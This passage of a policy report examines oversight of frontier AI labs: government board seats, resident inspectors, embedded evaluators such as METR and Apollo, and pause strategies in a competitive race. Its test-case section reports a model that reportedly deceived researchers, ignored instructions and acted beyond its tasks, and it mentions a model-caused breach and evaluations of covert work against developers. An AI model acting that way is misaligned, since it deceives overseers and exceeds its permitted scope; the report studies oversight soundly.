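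The Court left open whether Congress can protect officials who have no executive power. A commission that only voted shares and chose directors might argue that it was acting as an owner rather than enforcing the law. That argument would probably fail if the commission had to pursue goals set by Congress, such as public safety. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court upheld protections for Federal Reserve governors on the same day because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition." A new AI commission would have no such tradition.

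If a seven-member commission has staggered five-year terms, an average of 1.4 seats open each year. A new president who has to wait for vacancies needs nearly three years to replace a majority of four, but one who can fire members at will could remove all four on the first day. The directors the fired members had chosen might stay on the labs' boards for a while, but the new commissioners could replace them.

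### When does a company become part of the state?

A government that controls a company's board may also have to respect constitutional rights in how it runs the company. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), Michael Lebron sued Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, after it rejected his billboard display for being political. Amtrak was not a government agency under the law that created it, but the Supreme Court held that it was part of the government for First Amendment purposes, because the government had created it by a special law, for public objectives, and had kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors.

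A lab with one government director would not meet this test. A government majority on the board of OpenAI or Anthropic would come closer, but Congress did not create either company. A court might still extend the rule, since the justices warned against letting governments escape their constitutional duties by acting through a corporation.

If a court found that the lab was part of the government, a user whom the lab banned for political messages might be able to sue it, as Lebron sued Amtrak. Safety rules that restricted what people could say with a model could become harder to enforce. The lab would probably also lose the defense that worked for Anthropic in California, because a company that is part of the government would struggle to claim that the government had violated its freedom of speech.

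### Which safeguards would still work?

The simplest protection to write into a charter is to give the government only a minority of board seats. This limits its votes, but not what it learns or the threats it can make from outside. A minority of seats also offers little reassurance if a broad veto comes with it, as the golden share at US Steel shows.

Fixed terms would protect a director only if the president could not end them indirectly. Shapiro's seat at US Steel lacks this protection because it depends on his government job. It would be better to choose directors from outside the government and write their terms into the company's charter. The body that appoints them would also need some protection from the president, which Congress may be unable to provide after *Slaughter*.

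A nominating panel could still help, because a president who had to choose from its list of qualified candidates could not replace a director he removed with a loyalist. Under the Sanders bill, congressional leaders would draw up the lists, but they may belong to the president's party, so a panel of scientists or retired judges would be a stronger check. A president might challenge a binding list, because the Court wrote in *Slaughter* that Congress may not "saddle him" with people he can't work with.

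Splitting appointments between the federal government and the states would avoid part of this problem. *Slaughter* concerns the president's control over federal officials, so he could not use it to fire a director chosen by California's attorney general. But states have their own political interests. If California appointed a director at OpenAI today, it would be choosing one for a company it is suing.

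The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a supermajority before a commission acts. On a seven-member commission with no more than four members from one party, a five-vote rule would force the majority to win over at least one other commissioner. But a divided commission might then fail to act at all, and that risk could be too great if a lab was about to release a dangerous model.

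The law creating a seat could require the government to publish its instructions to its directors and any use of a veto. The Granite City phone call became public because people who knew about it told a newspaper. If a veto had no legal force until the government published it and the reasons for it, a chief executive who received such a call could ask for the order in writing. Officials could keep classified details out of the published version.

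These rules would work better if the government could restrain a lab but not compel it to act. A golden share could let the government delay a release for, say, 60 days on safety grounds, but never make a lab release a model, supply a customer or remove a safeguard. The government could not have used such a share to keep Granite City open or to win the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. An administration could still abuse it by delaying the models of a lab it disliked, so the lab would need a quick way to challenge the delay in court. Anthropic waited more than five months for judgment in California, far longer than a 60-day delay would last.

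## Would inspectors inside the lab do the job better?

Part-time directors usually hear about a safety decision after staff have made it. Outsiders who work inside the company every day would hear sooner. For decades, nuclear plants and large banks have had resident inspectors, who are officials stationed on site to watch daily operations and report to a regulator. Embedded evaluators do similar work at AI labs, but only with the lab's consent. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their first embedded evaluators in the autumn of 2026.

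### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the program after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Each site normally has at least two inspectors working there full-time. The NRC moves them to another site after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. On an ordinary day they visit the control room, read the operators' logs, sit in on planning meetings and check equipment themselves.

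Federal rules require a nuclear plant's operator to give Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors an office and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees." Staff may not warn each other that an inspector is coming. The inspectors report to a regional NRC office, not to anyone at the plant. Operators cover most of the cost through fees, but they pay the fees to the NRC, not to the inspectors, and cannot choose their inspector.

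When an inspector finds a significant problem, the NRC estimates how much it raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. The agency rates the problem green if the increase is less than one in a million, white up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red above that. Worse ratings bring more inspections, and the agency can order changes or suspend the plant's license. Where safety requires it, an order takes effect immediately, before any hearing.

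The inspectors cannot shut down a reactor on their own authority. They seldom need to, because the license sets limits in advance. If certain safety equipment fails, the operator must repair it within a fixed time or shut down, and the inspectors check that it does. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts, which makes responders pause by default, works similarly, but OpenAI wrote that rule for itself and can change it.

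Good access did not prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In late 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspected cracks at the top of the reactor and drafted an order to shut it down by December 31. The operator objected, and the agency let it run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the high-pressure water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to limit the operator's financial losses.

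### Examiners at large banks

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest US banks. Many of these examiners have worked in the banks' offices. They can read internal records and question bank officers. The Comptroller's office normally replaces the lead examiner at a large bank after five years.

An examiner who finds a weakness can issue a "matter requiring attention," which the bank must fix by a deadline. These findings go to the bank's board as well as its managers, and regulators expect the directors to make sure the bank fixes the weakness. If it doesn't, the regulator can lower the bank's rating, negotiate a private agreement, or issue a binding order. It can also fine the bank and remove its officers.

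Bank examiners and directors already work together, so in this respect banking is a better model for AI labs than nuclear power. The drawback is that a bank generally may not reveal what its examiners found, partly because bad news could start a run. So outsiders can't tell whether the examiners missed a problem or the regulator let it continue.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the New York Fed

One case, that of Silicon Valley Bank, became public because the bank collapsed. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day. A review published that April by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

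In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed the risk of rising interest rates, but they issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. They then planned to lower the bank's rating, but the bank failed before they finished. Supervisors were also still preparing an agreement to make the bank correct other weaknesses.

Barr's review blamed the bank's directors and managers first. It also found that supervisors felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before reaching a conclusion. The bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and supervision did not keep up. Frontier AI labs are growing faster than that, and evidence about their models is harder to interpret, so an inspector who waits for proof could easily act too late.

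Examiners at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York were too deferential. After the 2008 financial crisis, the bank asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine its failures. His 2009 report said that examiners were reluctant to challenge the banks they supervised, and that staff sought consensus and feared contradicting their superiors. He recommended hiring people who would speak up.

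Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to change that finding. The New York Fed fired her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* reported on in 2014. In one recording her boss calls a Goldman transaction "legal but shady," yet the examiners questioned the bank about it only gently. The New York Fed denied firing her over her findings, and she lost her lawsuit against it.

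Segarra's account is one side of an employment dispute, but it fits what Beim had heard from other staff. Examiners need a bank's cooperation every day and may hope to work there later. The prospect of a job would be more tempting at an AI lab, where an engineer's shares can be worth millions of dollars.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic has likened its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to that of the resident examiners who work inside banks. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check the company's safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that this access had begun. It explained that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Outsiders who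 have seen the evidence can still tell the public what they concluded.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks, and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, but it decides what falls into those categories.

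METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example of inspection inside a lab. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the assessment for eleven weeks, and that they held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data. That is roughly 1,100 hours, or as much time as an average public company director spends on a board in four and a half years. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

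The team estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. Most readers cannot check this estimate because Anthropic redacted more than half the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say so and to explain which conclusions depended on the redacted material.

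The work still exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In the public version of an August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the real figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A director who had read only the public statement would have been too confident.

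METR criticized Anthropic before it began working inside the company. In its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report's evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. For example, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no." METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, and expected Anthropic to revise the report. The criticism is a good sign of independence, since it would have been easier to just approve a conclusion METR agreed with.

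Outside review can be slow. Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, and METR's *Updates* dates its two reviews of that report to October 20 and November 5. The second came out 83 days after the report, and Anthropic had released newer models by then. Embedded staff might shorten this delay by starting their review before the report is finished.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is socially too close to Anthropic, and has no authority there that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

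His strongest point is about authority. A bank could not remove examiners it disliked. His point about ties is also valid, but the problem is hard to fix quickly because the people who can assess frontier models mostly know each other. Money seems a smaller problem. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it does not need the labs' fees, although it does need them to grant access.

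### OpenAI's narrower agreements

After Anthropic's promise, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access." OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with four organizations, whose access is narrower than "employee-like" suggests.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | What it can publish |
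|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Two reports, after possible redactions |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring systems | Findings, after possible redactions |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A report on released models only |
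| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask the team to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because the finding is unfavorable. The team cannot publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, the team can report that.

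Transluce has the most detailed public terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, with access that is not "employee-like." Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, can use a handful of models and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI decides whether to grant any requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

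Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI attributed most of the Hugging Face breach to a model of that kind, so under the same terms an evaluator who saw a similar danger could not tell the public about it. But OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) receives the full findings, and Transluce can take concerns to the committee directly. For public-interest directors, this is the most useful clause in any of the agreements, because it gives the SSC technical evidence from people whom OpenAI's management neither employs nor pays.

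Critics mostly object to the limits on contact with employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee outside an approved list contacts Apollo's staff, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

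The rule blocks one of the main benefits of having outsiders in the building, because employees are unlikely to report a problem in front of a company representative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organizations but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is standard for security flaws, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. It makes less sense when evaluators find that the company's evidence was weak, because readers could use that finding straight away.

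Transluce's terms include no power to stop a release, and the rights announced for the other evaluators are to investigate and publish. A lab could apparently release a model over its evaluators' objections. The evaluators' main threat is to leave and explain why, which would embarrass a company that had advertised their presence. But leaving also ends their access, and a lab can end it more quietly by not renewing a six-week agreement.

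### What the European Commission can order

The European Commission has the power that these evaluators lack. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if they are insufficient, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. The law allows access to source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or require the developer to withdraw or recall the model.

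A developer that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, though losing the European market could cost it much more.

But the Commission has no resident inspectors at the labs, so it has to learn of a danger from the company, from incident reports, or from a panel of independent scientists that can raise an alert under the Act. The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far the Commission could have intervened in an internal evaluation like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission's powers are only a few months old, and there is little record of how it uses them.

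Embedded evaluators could supply some of the knowledge the Commission needs. METR already gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. But the current agreements let labs redact what evaluators publish, and a regulator needs the unredacted version.

### Licensed private inspectors

Some scholars would have the government license private inspectors instead of hiring its own. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in a 2023 paper. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk. Each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, and the government would withdraw the license of any regulator that failed to deliver those outcomes.

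The main arguments for licensed private inspectors are skill and speed. A private body can pay engineers far more than a government agency can, and competition among several bodies would give them a reason to invent better tests. Labs would also have to admit licensed inspectors, rather than choosing whether to invite them. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, took a voluntary approach. Its original version would have given developers certified by an approved private body a defense against some lawsuits.

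Competition can also make inspectors lenient, because a lab choosing among them may prefer the one that demands the least. Bond issuers paid credit rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Clark's employer would be one of the labs choosing an inspector.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests a remedy. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied,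 and their factories then polluted less.

The same rules could apply to AI labs, which would pay into a common fund and have no say over which licensed body inspected them. Random assignment is harder, though, with so few qualified evaluators. An ambiguous test of a model's intentions is also harder to repeat than a smokestack reading. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has pointed out that reproducing a test may require access to a model's weights, EconoTimes reports.

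### Directors, inspectors and evaluators compared

No AI lab is known to have a resident inspector with powers like those of NRC inspectors, so that column describes resident inspectors at nuclear plants and banks.

| | Public-interest director | Resident inspector | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on site | Few; about 242 hours a year on all board work | Full-time, about 2,000 hours a year | Full-time, but sometimes only for weeks |
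| Technical skill | Usually general; a few specialists | Trained in the industry's hazards | High, within an agreed subject |
| Legal duty | To the company or its mission | To the regulator | Mainly what the agreement sets out |
| Power to stop | A vote, or a committee's right to halt a release | Through the regulator's orders | None announced |
| Publicity | Little; board papers are confidential | High in nuclear power, low in banking | Reports with redactions |
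| Risk of capture | Colleagues, and dependence on management | Daily contact and later jobs | Needs the lab's permission to stay |

An inspector would probably be better than a director at noticing trouble during training and testing. At OpenAI, an inspector with access to every team's records might have connected the agents' message board in May with the July server crash before testing resumed.

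The inspector would have needed good software to do this, because just reading the agents' 70,000 messages and files, at ten seconds each, would have taken one person about five weeks. Inspectors would have to use AI models to search such records, preferably models not made by the lab they are inspecting. Most of what inspectors need to see is digital, so full access to the records matters more than working in the lab's building.

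Directors, however, have powers that the federal inspectors at Massey's mine lacked. An inspector can report that monitors were off during a dangerous test, but only a board can replace an executive who keeps allowing it or change a bonus plan that rewards haste.

### Reporting to both the regulator and the board

A law could require each frontier AI lab to admit full-time inspectors, who would have to send serious findings to the regulator and the board's safety committee on the same day. Managers could not then filter what directors heard, and the directors could not later claim ignorance. Banks already have an arrangement close to this.

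Having inspectors report to both the regulator and the board is better than having them report to one only if each recipient still feels responsible for acting. Suppose an inspector recognizes a danger 80 percent of the time. The regulator acts on 70 percent of the warnings it gets and the board on 50 percent, independently of each other. Reporting only to the regulator leads to action in 56 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.7). Reporting to both raises this to 68 percent, because both fail to act on only 15 percent of warnings. But if each relaxes because the other is watching, so that the regulator acts on 50 percent of warnings and the board on 30 percent, the figure falls to 52 percent, lower than with the regulator alone.

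The law should therefore divide the work between the regulator and the board. The regulator could decide whether a dangerous test or release must stop, while the board would have to answer the regulator's findings in writing, by a deadline, and say what it had changed inside the company. If a finding stayed open past its deadline, the regulator would have to act or publish its reasons for not acting. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors faced no such rule, and the bank had 31 open findings.

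In an emergency, inspectors could have the power to pause a test or internal use for up to 72 hours, after which the regulator would have to confirm the pause or lift it. Ten mistaken pauses a year could delay a project by 30 days, so labs would reasonably want clear triggers, such as a model getting out of its test environment. A 72-hour pause would have covered the time between the July 4 crash and the July 7 restart at OpenAI.

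Embedded evaluators would still be useful alongside inspectors, especially for questions that no rules cover yet. They can also compare companies. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR wrote each company a private report before publishing a joint one. A safety committee could learn from such a comparison whether its lab's monitoring was unusually weak, much as nuclear boards learn from INPO's peer reviews.

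Each additional outsider with access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Inspectors who can see unreleased models at several labs would be a more attractive target than the staff of any single lab, and would need security at least as good as the labs' own.

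Without waiting for a new law, labs could guarantee embedded evaluators a fixed term of a year or more, let any employee speak to them privately, and send the evaluators' unredacted reports to the directors responsible for safety. Transluce's agreement already provides for such reporting at OpenAI. Anthropic set December 15 as its target for proposing how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence, according to EconoTimes.

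## Can one company's board slow an industry-wide race?

Directors and inspectors can hold back only the lab they oversee, while its rivals carry on. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development. According to the letter's text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down, but a lab that slows alone may lose.

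### What a pause does to a lead

Suppose a lab is L months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for d months while the rival keeps working at the same speed. If d is smaller than L, the lab still reaches the next level of ability first. If d is larger, the rival gets there d − L months before the lab.

The top labs seem to have short leads over one another. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra came two days apart in September. Release dates are only a rough guide, since a lab can finish a model without releasing it. Schneier and Sanders put free models a few months behind. The table assumes a lead of one month over the closest rival and three months over the best free models.

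| Length of pause | Against a rival one month behind | Against free models three months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Half a month ahead | Two and a half months ahead |
| One month | Level | Two months ahead |
| Three months | Two months behind | Level |
| Six months | Five months behind | Three months behind |

Two weeks is how long OpenAI paused certain frontier training after the Hugging Face breach, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Six months is what the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, asked of every lab in a 2023 open letter. No lab paused, as Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

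The type of pause matters as much as its length. Postponing a release reduces sales, but it barely slows research if staff keep improving the model in the meantime. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a different kind of delay on November 30. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. If the new model would speed up that research by 10 percent, each wait would set the research back about 1.4 days, or a little over eight days a year for six models. Even a lab with a one-month lead could lose that much time and stay ahead. But 14 days is a short time to find a problem that a model may be hiding.

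### When a lone pause still helps

A pause may prevent a lab from causing an accident, even if the lab loses its lead. Suppose a cautious lab's next model has a 4 percent chance of causing a serious accident and a rival's has a 6 percent chance. If a three-month pause halves the cautious lab's risk, the expected number of accidents falls from 0.10 to 0.08, whichever lab finishes first. The Hugging Face breach was an accident of this kind. A pause does much less to stop criminals who will use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, because they can wait for the rival's model.

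A public pause also gives others information. For example, OpenAI's August warning about Astra's hacking ability gave other labs and governments a reason to look for the same danger in similar models. The LessWrong post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that the usual case against one lab pausing alone leaves out effects like these.

The evidence that other labs follow one company's lead is mixed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days after Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, OpenAI paused some of its work. Anthropic kept to its position. After Amodei called for a slower pace in September, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports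 that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The labs quickly copied a statement and a fairly easy commitment, which is weak evidence that they would copy a delay that required a real sacrifice.

Competition for staff gives rival companies some reason to follow when one acts more cautiously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused. A board considering a delay should therefore account for its effect on staff retention as well as the risk of losing customers.

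### The race as a game

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote the best-known formal model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its skill minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. If it is unsafe, everyone suffers a disaster. A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing.

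Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore does better by cutting safety whenever s is greater than Δ/e. The leader must limit its own safety to Δ/e to stay ahead, unless its lead is large enough to allow full safety.

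| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

The paper's main result is that more teams and more enmity between them can both raise the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the paper also finds that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities. A team that knows its rival is close also knows how much safety it must give up to win. AI labs publish their models' test scores, so they have a good deal of this information.

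A small extension of the model shows what a board could achieve by holding back alone. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the leader's charter binds it to full safety whatever its rivals do, the follower can win with any safety level below 0.7, so it picks one just under that. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster falls to about 30 percent because the follower no longer has to hurry.

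With a third team, the leader's restraint can make disaster more likely. If the third team is 0.1 behind the follower, those two race each other once the leader holds back. The winner's safety falls to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent, which is higher than if the leader had kept racing. There are about five frontier labs, so the three-team case looks more like the present than the two-team case does. However, the model assumes that only the first AI matters and that each team chooses its safety level once, so it fits a single decisive breakthrough better than a series of AI systems that can each cause an accident.

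### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In its first scaling policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless adequate safety measures were already in place. Version 3.0 removed that promise on February 24, 2026. According to the newsletter Memorandum, a pause now requires Anthropic to be at the front of the race and the risk of catastrophe to be material. *The pause Anthropic deleted* objects that the company's own leaders decide whether both conditions are met. It quotes the policy's argument that pausing while less careful developers move ahead "could result in a world that is less safe".

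Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports. The three-team example gives him some support. But if five labs all adopted a rule that applies only to the leader, at most one would ever have to pause. In a close race, each could plausibly deny being the leader, and none would pause.

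OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a different condition, under which the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment will not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The announcement is a useful check because outsiders could at least dispute OpenAI's reasoning.

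Anthropic's position on pacing has shifted since the summer. In June it wrote that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports the company's view that pausing alone would mainly change who was in the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. Mowshowitz likewise concluded from the company's October share filing that it would not do the rest on its own.

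A month later, Anthropic went slightly further by postponing pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Amodei called this a precaution, not a response to an incident. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It seems reasonable for a lab with a short lead to take small steps alone and make large ones depend on what others do. But executives can always find a rival who is moving faster, so directors should ask in advance what evidence about rivals would justify not slowing down.

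The directors' own decisions are harder to establish. Anthropic's board presumably approved the February change, since the policy requires its consent, but the trustees have not revealed what they advised. There is no public record of a vote by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on the clause about competitors. Amodei announced the delay in pre-training himself, and Lotz's account of it mentions neither the board nor the trust.

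### A test case: GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI showed restraint on September 28, 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In testing, the model reportedly ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

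OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, publicly attributed the decision to the model falling short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether the SSC ordered the decision, agreed to it or only heard about it. The committee had formally asked for two delays before May, so it might have done the same here. Still, the case is better evidence of restraint by management than by directors.

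Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9 without waiting for OpenAI. OpenAI released the next model in its series, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month, so the replacement came at most two months after the planned launch. Under the assumptions in the first table, OpenAI could have lost a one-month lead in that time, but not a three-month lead.

OpenAI probably lost less than the table implies, because it canceled a release and kept developing the next model. It had also launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two smaller models, Sol and Luna, later that month, so customers already had new models to use. The case shows that a lab can reject a finished model in the middle of a race and return within weeks, but it is much weaker evidence that a board could stop a large training run for six months.

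### Binding several labs at once

A law that applied to every lab would change their incentives more than any single board could. In the Armstrong model, if the law requires all teams to choose a safety level of at least 0.8, a follower that is 0.1 behind can no longer overtake the leader by going lower. The leader can then choose 0.9 and still win, and with e = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 90 to 10 percent. A common minimum therefore leaves a careful company some room to exceed it, provided the others comply.

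OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how strong the regulator should be. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that no single lab should decide the pace of AI development. It proposes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate the most capable models before release. The center could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and a developer could release its model without penalty if the center missed its deadline. Khan (2026), in a critique with the same title, points out that the center's staffing would limit the force of such a requirement. She contrasts OpenAI's proposal with Anthropic's, under which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

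Anthropic's version is far more useful to a cautious board, because directors who wanted to delay a model could expect the regulator to stop a rival from releasing one with the same defect. Under OpenAI's version, they would know only that the rival had received a critical report.

Neither of these release checks would directly limit the speed of research. In his November essay, Amodei expands his principles for legislation to include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes regulating when developers in a country may build AI above a given level of ability. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic will publish its own detailed policy on the pace of AI development by that date.

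Labs could also make an agreement without waiting for Congress. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged them to do so in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). The most developed plan is Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*. Under it, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the developers have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. In one version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses.

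### Antitrust law

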